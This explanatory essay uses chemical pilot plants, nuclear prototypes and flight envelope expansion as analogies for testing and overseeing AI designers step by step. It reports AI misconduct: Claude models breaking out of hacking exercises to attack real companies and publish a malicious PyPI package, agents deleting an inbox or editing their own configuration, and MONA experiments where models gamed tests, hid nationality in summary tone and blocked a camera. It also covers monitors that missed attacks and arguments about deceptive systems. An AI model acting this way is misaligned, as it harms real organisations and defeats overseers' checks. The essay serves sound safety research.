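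This only works if the pilot's errors differ from the simulation's. Suppose half of the variance in the simulation's error comes from assumptions that the pilot shares, such as a perfectly clean feed. The winner would then score about 3.4 in the pilot, still 1.1 units too high. The plastics company that tested with simulated waste would have learned little about cigarette butts from a pilot that used the same simulated waste.

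A bad design can also pass a pilot test because the pilot plant loses heat easily, as T2's glass reactor did, or because the run is too short. A search through thousands of designs makes these weaknesses more dangerous, because it is likely to find a design that passes because of them. Unlike pipes and tanks, a plant's control software can detect a test and behave differently during it, much as Volkswagen's did. This matters more if the same AI system designs the plant and writes the software.

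### Making a test harder to fit

The simplest remedy for luck is to retest the winning design with a test that played no part in choosing it. But if the designer sees the result, adjusts the design and tries again, the design gradually fits the new test as well. Overseers therefore need to keep some tests back or limit how much detail they reveal. Limiting detail makes repairs harder, because engineers need to know why a design failed. A new test also has to differ from the old one in the ways that matter, or it will have the same flaws.

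Overseers can choose the conditions themselves after the designer has submitted the final design. They could pick batches of feed, temperatures and changes in load at random from everything the full-size plant will have to handle. If a design fails in 5 percent of those conditions, 20 random trials have a 64 percent chance of revealing it, and about 60 trials are needed for a 95 percent chance. Sixty trials may be practical if each takes a day, but not if each takes six weeks. Random choice also can't reveal a failure in conditions that nobody thought to include.

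Longer runs prevent a designer from doing well on the test by trading later performance for early performance, as with the fading catalyst. The run would have to last more than eight weeks for the better of those two catalysts to come out ahead, and corrosion can take years to appear. Engineers sometimes speed up ageing by running equipment hotter than normal, but they then have to assume that heat speeds up every kind of damage in a known way. That assumption is least certain for an unfamiliar design.

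Limits on the number of submissions matter most when a designer can submit many versions of the same idea. In the earlier cost example, a bad design had a 30 percent chance of passing the pilot. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one bad version passes is 66 percent with three versions and 97 percent with ten. Good designs would almost always pass too, so the pilot would lose most of its value.

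A strict limit on attempts would also rule out good designs that failed through bad luck or needed one repair. A company could allow another attempt if engineers have identified the fault and explained how the change fixes it, but not if the designer has only produced another variant. The limit doesn't stop an AI system from screening a million designs in simulation before it submits one, so overseers also need to know how many it considered.

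Independent operators can stop a designer's own staff from adjusting the pilot by hand, choosing the best moment to take samples or ending the run before trouble starts. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it had two outside laboratories make and test Claude's proteins. But outsiders may know the process less well and fail a good design through inexperience. If the designer's company pays them, they may also hesitate to report bad results. Independent operators wouldn't have caught Volkswagen's software if they had followed the published test schedule. In a plant, operators could replace the designer's control software with their own, or check whether the designer's software responds differently to data from the pilot and from normal operation.

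The last check is to compare test results with what happens in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the difference between the two for its models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining tests with audits that look for bad behaviour and with monitoring during training and use, because each method misses some problems. The owner of a chemical plant can likewise compare its first year of operation with the pilot's results. The owner will already have paid for the plant by then, but can still avoid building a second one with the same fault.

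## Can new AI systems themselves be tested at small scale first?

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the designs overseers must judge include new training methods and models. Training a leading model resembles building a chemical plant because the company commits a huge sum to one run and learns how well the result works only at the end. AI companies have therefore developed their own pilots.

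### Small training runs as pilots

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. At a loss of 2.66, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−2.66, or 7 percent. The probability rises to 12 percent at a loss of 2.09.

When developers train a series of similar models with more and more compute (the total amount of calculation), the loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

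L = E + A × C^−b

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. Developers find E, A and b by fitting the curve to small runs.

Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.20, 2.90 and 2.66. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.24, which is 80 percent as much. If that pattern continues, the loss follows the formula E + A/Cᵇ, where C is compute, E is 1.70, A is 1.50 and b is 0.097. A run with a million units, 10,000 times as many as the largest pilot, should reach a loss of 1.70 + 1.50 × 0.8⁶, or about 2.09. The three pilots together use about 0.01 percent of the compute of the full run.

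Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.67, the forecast would have been 2.18. That change in the forecast is almost as large as the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute, so companies fit the curve to many small runs rather than three.

The method's best-known success came in 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A year earlier, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI had shown how to transfer training settings between models of different sizes. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch of text. The best rate normally depends on the model's size, but the researchers rescaled the model's internal quantities so that the best rate stayed nearly constant, much as engineers look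 for dimensionless numbers that are the same in small and large plants. They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion.

A smooth curve fitted to small runs can also be misleading. Based on its 2020 scaling law, OpenAI advised developers with ten times more compute to use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow by about the same factor. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. DeepMind attributed the earlier error partly to small runs whose learning-rate schedule didn't match the amount of text. For two years, companies that followed OpenAI's advice built models that were too large for their training data.

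### Where extrapolation fails

People use a model to write code or answer questions, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that it will do either well. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a task has many steps, steady progress on each step looks like a sudden jump in success on the whole task. A pilot model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete only about one task in 100, so its developers would have very little to extrapolate from.

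Some trends reverse as models get larger. In one test, models had to say whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which got nearly every question right.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* to see how common such surprises are. Only 39 percent of cases closely fit the pattern researchers had hoped for, in which task performance, after a suitable mathematical transformation, follows a straight line as the loss falls. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

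Performance on a task may be predictable even when it doesn't follow a straight line. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the model's input to the formula, and reports that the resulting formula held over a thousandfold range of training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to predict how accuracy will develop. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But that data came only from openly available models, and the error on the task that matters can be much larger than the average.

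Behaviour is harder to forecast than ability because it depends heavily on what developers reward during training. AISI found that more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which suggests that a large model's behaviour can't be predicted by simple extrapolation from a small one's.

An AI agent may also change after its test. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system that keeps producing new behaviour can't be permanently certified as safe, since its later actions may differ from everything the testers saw. They describe an agent whose user had told it to ask before acting on email. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software compressed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. A short trial on a few dozen messages might never have filled the memory. Another agent added instructions to its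 own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both faults depend on how long and how heavily people use the system, much as impurities build up in a recycle stream as a plant runs.

### When trial and error stops working

Engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that humanity will probably survive if this loop works for advanced AI, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on cases where it fails. Two widely discussed cases are a sudden jump in AI ability and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth adds several that require neither.

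The loop fails when people hide problems instead of fixing them. Developers who are paid to reduce the number of error messages, for example, can earn the money by making the program fail silently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Wentworth thinks this also hides problems, because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook.

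Testing also fails when nobody asks the right question. Suppose an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator passes every test of its output, but nobody asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Asking an AI adviser helps only if people can judge the answer. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could only find out which of two advisers was right about a strange black powder by running a dangerous experiment he didn't understand.

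Some harms take too long to appear in a small trial. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and the damage became clear only after decades of large-scale use. In other cases, people can measure only a substitute for what they want. For example, trial and error can show which message persuades a voter, but not whether the voter would be right to agree.

Chemical companies and drug regulators already face harms that appear slowly and problems that their tests weren't designed to find, and they respond with longer runs, hazard studies and monitoring after approval. Hidden problems are a greater danger in AI because developers can use a failed test to train the model until it passes, which can make the problem harder to detect without fixing it.

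Wentworth's argument is better as advice on where to do research than as a forecast. It doesn't estimate how often the loop will fail, and even where the loop could work, things may still go badly if developers skip the tests. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes relying on the loop for early human-level systems. Developers would give top priority to safeguards for catching and correcting misaligned models, meaning those with aims their developers didn't intend. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, explores whether developers could move in careful steps from a mostly obedient system to one that fully accepts correction, but still calls it reckless to try this with a superintelligence.

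### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that some step up in capability will be too large for any series of tests to cover. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that somebody will eventually run an AI system able to kill everyone, and that if it tries, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. The methods for making it safe must therefore work on the "first critical try", with evidence only from weaker systems. He thinks that evidence won't be enough, because strong systems will differ from weak ones in ways that matter.

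Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they describe a gap between "Before", when people can survive a failure, and "After", when they can't.

The claim that some system will be able to take over is the part that Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, examines most closely. He separates four situations:

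| Who could disempower humanity | Can people prevent the situation from arising? |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems working together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems seeking power separately, within a short time | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them doesn't help |
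| Several systems seeking power separately, over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system could ever succeed. But he expects some group of systems will probably be able to if AI development continues unabated. Avoiding one critical try may therefore only replace it with another.

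Everyone in this debate accepts that people can't learn from a failure that kills them. Carlsmith points out that this is true of every extinction risk, and is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could be poisoned, but bottled water is almost never poisoned.

The main disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try but argues that people can learn about safety before it. He expects researchers to get plenty of feedback from experiments, including small-scale models of the failures they fear. Carlsmith adds that astronauts landed on the Moon at the first attempt because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous tests. The Saturn V's long programme of ground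 firings fits his point.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, accepts that people learn something from early tests but doubts that they learn enough. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that fell silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel vapours had probably leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over 11 months without gravity, and then exploded. NASA had good physics, experience with earlier probes and tests on the ground, but no ground test reproduced those 11 months. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, and that the essay's examples can't settle the question.

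The strongest reason to expect small-scale results to transfer poorly is that a weak system has less to gain from misbehaving. A person who returns a $10 loan hasn't shown that you can trust them with a billion dollars, because stealing $10 was never worthwhile. Similarly, an AI system that wants power but can't yet take it has a reason to behave well. *AGI Ruin* treats this kind of deception as one of many problems that will appear only in very capable systems, and guesses that about half of the others will appear after this one does.

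Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance and move on to the later problems once they solve it. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter. He also rejects the idea of one drastic change from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training AI systems for safety as their ability gradually rises. But he concedes that a company can build a profitable AI product without solving the underlying problem, so no one will have to solve it in time to succeed commercially.

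Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, made a similar case for gradual steps in the discussion of his *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He argued that AI systems will take on the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. He finds it unlikely that successive models would hide their aims perfectly while still failing at other things. He expects people to see many failures of increasing size, although they might explain them away. His critics replied that surviving those failures would not show what a system does when it has a real chance to take over, since nobody can safely give it that chance as a test.

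Each side is right about a different kind of fault. Suppose developers test five models of increasing size, and a fault has a 30 percent chance of appearing in each. They have an 83 percent chance of seeing it at least once, so small steps help a lot. If a system misbehaves only when it can win, the chance is zero, however many steps the developers take. Such a system passes as easily as a safe one, so in the pilot-plant calculation the test has no value against that fault. Finding it would require a different kind of test, such as one that examines the model's internal workings. By contrast, xenon at X-10 was tiny at low power but still measurable.

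### Releasing a model in stages

When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It then released three larger versions, each no more than three times the size of the one before: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

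OpenAI had already trained all four versions before the first release, so this was a gradual rollout rather than stepwise verification. The hold points also applied only to OpenAI. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained for about $50,000.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute, which also counts improvements in method, grew fourfold. A run with 100 times the compute of the last tested model would need tests partway through, at 4, 16 and 64 times that model's compute. If a model proved too dangerous for the safeguards in place, the company had to pause. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

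By 2026, leading companies normally tested a finished model themselves, gave outside evaluators access, and then released it with safeguards such as classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests). Some of these tests leave the safeguards off to find out what the model itself can do. A model can therefore do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

### Tests that reached the real world

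On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs.

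The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. One fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

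Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to get money for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to go further into its systems.

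In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

These failures raise the expected cost of a small test. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each did $1 million of damage, they would add about $43 to the average cost of a run. If a more capable model failed at the same rate but did $1 billion of damage each time, they would add about $43,000. A chemical company can watch its one pilot plant around the clock, but that is harder for an AI company running hundreds of thousands of tests. Neither Anthropic nor the first two victims it reached had noticed the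 attacks when they happened.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models seemed to believe everything they found was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Investigators reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added clues that its surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model had originally stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original good behaviour may have been luck.

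Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. None of them had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence for learning step by step, since a failure that people survived led to a better test. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the lower figure.

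A more realistic test would be more informative but more dangerous if it leaked. The nearest AI equivalent of the small sealed cells that revealed T2's second reaction is a closed network with monitors that can stop a run immediately. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated.

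## What would a rule for incremental design require of an AI designer?

An AI system could obey an instruction to "take small steps" in many ways, some of them useless. A workable rule has to define the largest permitted step and list what the designer must submit before taking it.

Suppose an AI system designs a $100 million plant to make 100 tonnes of solvent a day. Two of its five steps are familiar and three are new: a catalyst that nobody has used commercially, a reactor that must keep 1,000 tubes of catalyst at nearly the same temperature, and a membrane that recovers unreacted feed for recycling. So far, a laboratory has run the catalyst for 200 hours on purified feed, making one kilogram of solvent a day. Building the plant now would mean increasing output by a factor of 100,000 in one step. If each new step independently has an 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all three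 work is only 51 percent. All these figures are invented.

### How large a step should the rule allow?

Overseers could measure the leap in at least five ways, and a designer could game each of them.

| Measure | Value for the leap | How a designer could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | 100,000 | Cite a large test that used water instead of the real mixture | Count only tests under real conditions, separately for each new step |
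| Number of new steps | 3 | Describe the reactor and membrane as one "reaction section" | Overseers decide where one step ends and the next begins |
| Share of design data from working plants | 30% | Add familiar equipment to raise the share | Count only the data that the new steps affect |
| Distance outside the validated range | A year of operation is 40 times the longest run | Extend the range with one short run at extreme conditions | Require tests of the conditions in combination |
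| Worst loss | $100 million, plus any injuries | Leave the worst accident out of the hazard study | An independent team does the study |

The fourth safeguard matters because each variable can be within its tested range while the combination is untested. A catalyst that has run for 4,000 hours at 300°C and for 10 hours at 340°C may still fail after 1,000 hours at 340°C.

If the rule limited only one measure, a designer searching thousands of options would tend to find plants that score well on it and are risky in other ways. Limiting a weighted total has a similar weakness, because the designer can offset an extra new step with a smaller scale factor. Separate limits on all five measures reduce both problems.

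A sixth measure could catch novelty that the other five miss. Sheth and colleagues define a system's output as novel if it becomes harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge stays fixed. Overseers could freeze their own model of the process at one hold point and measure how badly it predicts the results of the next test. They would know that error only after the test, so beforehand they could compare forecasts from several independent models. If the models disagree widely about a design, it is probably a large step.

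The rule also needs a number for each limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for how many actions an AI agent should take between checks, and it works equally well for new steps in a plant. Let p be the chance that each new step works, given that the earlier ones do, and let τ be the lowest acceptable chance that all of them work. The most new steps a build should contain is

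ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down.

With τ at 75 percent, the limit is one new step if p is 80 percent and five if p is 95 percent. The designer has an incentive to overstate p, so overseers should estimate it from the record of similar steps.

Li and colleagues also recommend placing checks before irreversible actions. In one of their examples, an agent takes 100 actions, each at least 95 percent reliable, and every check corrects at least 99 percent of errors. With a check after every 13 actions, the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 percent. With a single check at the end, the risk is at most 1 percent. The single check looks better only because the model assumes that errors can still be corrected at that point. A check on a finished plant can't recover the $100 million, so the hold point has to come before the company orders the equipment.

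### What a staged proposal contains

Under the rule, the AI system would have to propose a series of builds. For each one it would state the uncertainty that the build resolves, a numerical prediction, and the results that count as a pass or a reason to stop. The solvent plant could have four builds before the full-size one:

| Build | Uncertainty | Prediction, with 80% range | Pass | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
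| 1. One full-size tube, $2 million | Does the catalyst last? | 92% yield after 4,000 hours (89–94%) | At least 88% | Below 80% |
| 2. Ten tubes, $5 million | Does the cooling reach every tube? | Hottest tube 4°C above average (2–6°C) | At most 8°C | Above 15°C |
| 3. The same ten tubes with the membrane and recycle stream, $5 million | Do impurities build up? | 0.4% impurities after eight weeks (0.2–0.7%) | At most 1%, and no longer rising | Above 3% |
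| 4. 100 tubes, $25 million | Does the whole process run reliably? | 90% of capacity in months 7 to 12 (82–95%) | At least 85% | Below 60% |

Build 1 has a scale factor of 100, which is acceptable because a failure would cost little and a single tube holds little material. Each later build adds at most one new step and is at most ten times the size of the one before it. The full-size plant is also ten times the size of build 4.

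The designer must give its predictions to someone else before each build starts, so it can't revise them later. The pass mark should be based on what the next build needs, such as the lowest yield at which the plant makes money. If a result falls between "pass" and "stop", the designer can explain the fault, propose a repair and try again.

Each new step also needs a fallback. If the catalyst fades, the company could fill the same tubes with an older one that yields 84 percent. If the membrane clogs, it could install an ordinary distillation column for another $6 million. Managers may find it easier to stop at a hold point if they still have a usable plan.

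Reviewers need measurements from outside the designer's own files. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help. Similarly, two catalysts could have identical design files while one contains a trace of poison introduced by its manufacturer.

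Suppose that good designs always pass, that each of the first three builds catches 90 percent of faults in its new step, and that build 4 catches 90 percent of whatever remains:

| | Full-size plants that fail | Cost per working plant |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 49% | $195 million |
| Builds 1 to 3, then full size | 7% | $126 million |
| Builds 1 to 4, then full size | 1% | $146 million |

The first three builds clearly pay for themselves. Build 4 does so only if it earns back about $19 million from selling solvent or if a failure at full size would do about $290 million of further damage. The size of the worst loss should therefore determine how strict the other limits are. A tenfold limit makes more sense for a plant full of toxic gas than for one that handles something harmless. Other fields would need different numbers, such as the fourfold limit in Anthropic's first scaling policy.

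### Scoring the designer's predictions

Overseers learn something about the design when a build passes, and they can also learn about the designer by checking how accurate its predictions were. Suppose build 2 passes with its hottest tube running 7.5°C above average, but the designer had predicted 2 to 6°C. The designer has probably misunderstood something about the cooling, and reviewers should find the cause before anyone builds a reactor with ten times as many tubes.

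Designers might exaggerate their confidence to win approval. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that discourages this. If a designer gives an event probability q, its penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Suppose build 1 has a 60 percent chance of passing. A designer that reports 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, while one that claims 90 percent averages 0.33. Whatever the true probability is, a designer minimises its average penalty by reporting it.

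The results of a few predictions can considerably change how much an overseer trusts a designer's stated confidence. Suppose the overseer is 80 percent sure that the designer is well calibrated, meaning that its 80 percent ranges contain the result 80 percent of the time. The alternative is that the designer is overconfident and its ranges contain the result only 40 percent of the time. If 5 of the first 10 results fall inside their ranges, the overseer should be only about 35 percent sure that the designer is well calibrated. This calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. One wrong assumption about heat transfer could cause errors in all ten, so overseers need results from several parts of the process or from several projects.

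The overseer can then adjust the permitted step, for example by letting a designer with a good record scale up by a factor of 10 and one with a poor record by a factor of 3. A new version of the AI system should start a new record, since it may make different errors from the old one.

An AI designer could game this too by building up a good record on easy predictions, so overseers should choose the quantities it predicts and compare its score with that of a standard simulator. If the designer also controls the pilot, it could steer the run towards its forecast, which is another reason to use independent operators. And a record built on cheap tests doesn't show how a deceptive designer would behave when more is at stake.

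### The US prototype rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already requires some of this for unusual reactors. Its rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), applies to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that keep the reactor safe in new ways. An applicant can satisfy the rule in two ways.

The first is to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature through analysis, tests, experience or a combination. The applicant must also show that the features work acceptably together, and must have enough data to check the computer models used in the safety analysis. The data must cover normal operation, sudden changes and specified accidents. They must also cover the steady mix of fresh and used fuel that a reactor reaches only after several refuellings, so a short test of a new core isn't enough.

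The second is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations elsewhere defines a prototype as similar to the standard plant "in all features and size", although it may have extra safety features. A prototype is therefore full-size, much larger than a pilot plant. The rule requires evidence about each safety feature, but it does not limit the scale factor or the number of new steps. It also does not cover commercial failure, so a safe reactor that runs at half its intended output could still satisfy it.

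In October 2026 the NRC added a third source of evidence by letting applicants use information from demonstration reactors that the US energy or defence departments have authorised. According to the NRC, applicants must address any changes to the design, its hazards, its site or its safety assumptions since that authorisation. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that the change follows President Trump's May 2025 orders for faster approvals, which critics say reduce the NRC's independence. An AI designer's proposal could similarly list every difference from the last build that passed. Reusing an earlier review saves work but also carries over any mistakes in it.

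### Kairos Power's test units

Kairos Power, a Californian company developing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, has planned a sequence much like the one in the solvent example. It first builds test units about the size of its first reactor, but without nuclear fuel. This removes most of the danger while keeping the scale factor close to 1.

| Installation | Purpose | Status in September 2026 |
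|---|---|---|
| ETU 1 | Test the main systems together with hot salt | Finished, dismantled in 2024 |
| ETU 2 | Test modular construction and operating procedures | Follows ETU 1 and closely resembles Hermes 1 |
| ETU 3 | Test shielding and remote maintenance | First phase of testing complete |
| Hermes 1 | Run a low-power nuclear reactor | Under construction |
| Hermes 2 | Supply 50 megawatts of electricity to the grid | Construction began in April 2026 |

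Kairos Power's *The Engineering Test Unit Program* reports that ETU 1 pumped salt for more than 2,000 hours and moved its control elements more than 25,000 times. The company made 14 tonnes of the salt for the test, its first industrial-scale production. The Department of Energy's *Kairos Power Wraps up Molten Salt Testing Project* adds that the salt reached 675°C and that staff inspected 1,673 dummy fuel pebbles. Some of the most useful lessons were about manufacturing. Long waits for parts led Kairos to make more components itself, and it later added a workshop for reactor vessels.

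Engineers use ETU 3's reduced-scale copy of the space around the Hermes 2 reactor to test concrete shielding and tools for connecting pipes remotely, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026). None of the test units can show how the reactor behaves with real fuel. A salt loop without fission can test only some of the new steps, just as CP-1 and X-10 could.

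Hermes 1 will be the first nuclear test, at up to 35 megawatts of heat. Hermes 2 will need only three or four times as much heat, roughly 110 to 125 megawatts, to make its 50 megawatts of electricity. But Kairos started building Hermes 2 before Hermes 1 had run, so the steps overlap, as they did at Hanford. Lessons from Hermes 1 can still change Hermes 2, but changes will cost more as construction proceeds.

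Outside funding and licensing create some hold points. The Department of Energy is investing up to $303 million in Hermes 1 and made the ETU 2 reactor vessel a contract milestone, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos Power fabricates and installs test unit reactor vessel*. Hermes 1 needs an operating licence in addition to its construction permit. According to Kairos Power, the South Korean builder Samsung C&T agreed in September 2026 to provide up to $100 million in money and engineering services for Hermes 2, subject to regulatory approval. Kairos Power expects its approach to make costs more predictable, but this will remain untested until it has built and run its reactors.

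### Widening the limits of a test aircraft

Flight testers work with a full-size aircraft from the start and gradually increase its speed, height and manoeuvring loads. They call this envelope expansion. One of the main dangers is flutter, in which the air feeds energy into a vibrating wing until it breaks.

In a flight flutter test, the pilot flies at a fixed speed while a device or a sharp movement of the controls shakes the wing. Engineers measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away, and compare it with their prediction. They clear the next speed only if enough damping remains. If damping is 6 percent at 300 knots, 5 percent at 320 and 4 percent at 340, the trend reaches zero at 420 knots, so a flight at 360 looks reasonable and a flight at 410 doesn't. Damping can fall suddenly, so engineers raise the speed in small steps near the predicted limit. US rules require flight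 flutter tests for new airliner designs and analysis showing a 15 percent speed margin beyond the design dive speed.

In 1967, an untested combination of speed and equipment badly damaged an X-15 rocket plane. The plane had flown at Mach 6.33, more than six times the speed of sound, but had reached only about Mach 5 with a dummy jet engine mounted underneath. In October its pilot flew it at Mach 6.70 with the dummy engine. Shock waves around the engine concentrated the heat and burned holes in its mounting. The pilot landed safely, but that aircraft never flew again.

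An AI designer could use the same method within each build. The full-size solvent plant could start at 25 percent of its feed rate and move to 50, 75 and 100 percent, with the designer predicting the hottest tube's temperature at each level. These steps cost little because the company can turn the feed down again. But the company has already paid for the plant by then, so the steps limit accidents more than wasted investment.

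### MONA, a training method based on short steps

The closest method in machine learning, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes how developers train a system. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results, and systems sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing what their developers wanted. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases in which this takes several steps, with an early action making a later trick possible.

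In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

- **Ordinary training:** immediate reward + later rewards
- **MONA:** immediate reward + overseer's approval

The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful when the system acts. Training does not reward it for preparing a trick that succeeds later.

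Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments, each designed so that a multi-step trick would be rewarded. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate tests it had never seen. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better code. The plots show ten training runs per method.

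In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and nationality every time. The ordinary model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and so scored higher than it could have without using nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. When a teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 was Welsh, the summary was favourable and cited her low debt. When the same teacher was English, the summary was unfavourable and cited how little money she had to spare. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its results.

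In the third experiment, an agent moved around a grid and was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each move. A camera ended the game after the first box, so an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. The fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't learn to do this. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but some settings still gave good results without cheating.

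An AI designer that writes its own test procedures could learn a trick like the one in the programming experiment. If it were rewarded when the finished plant was approved, it might learn to write a lenient procedure for build 1 so that a weak catalyst would pass later. Under MONA, its reward for writing the procedure would depend on how good the overseer judged the procedure to be.

The experiments don't show that MONA makes a designer propose small builds. The method limits how far ahead training gives credit, but a proposal for the complete $100 million plant could still be a single step. It also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and safely smaller than a step that could do unacceptable harm. For a first-of-a-kind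 plant, the overseer may not be able to judge even one design document accurately without a physical test.

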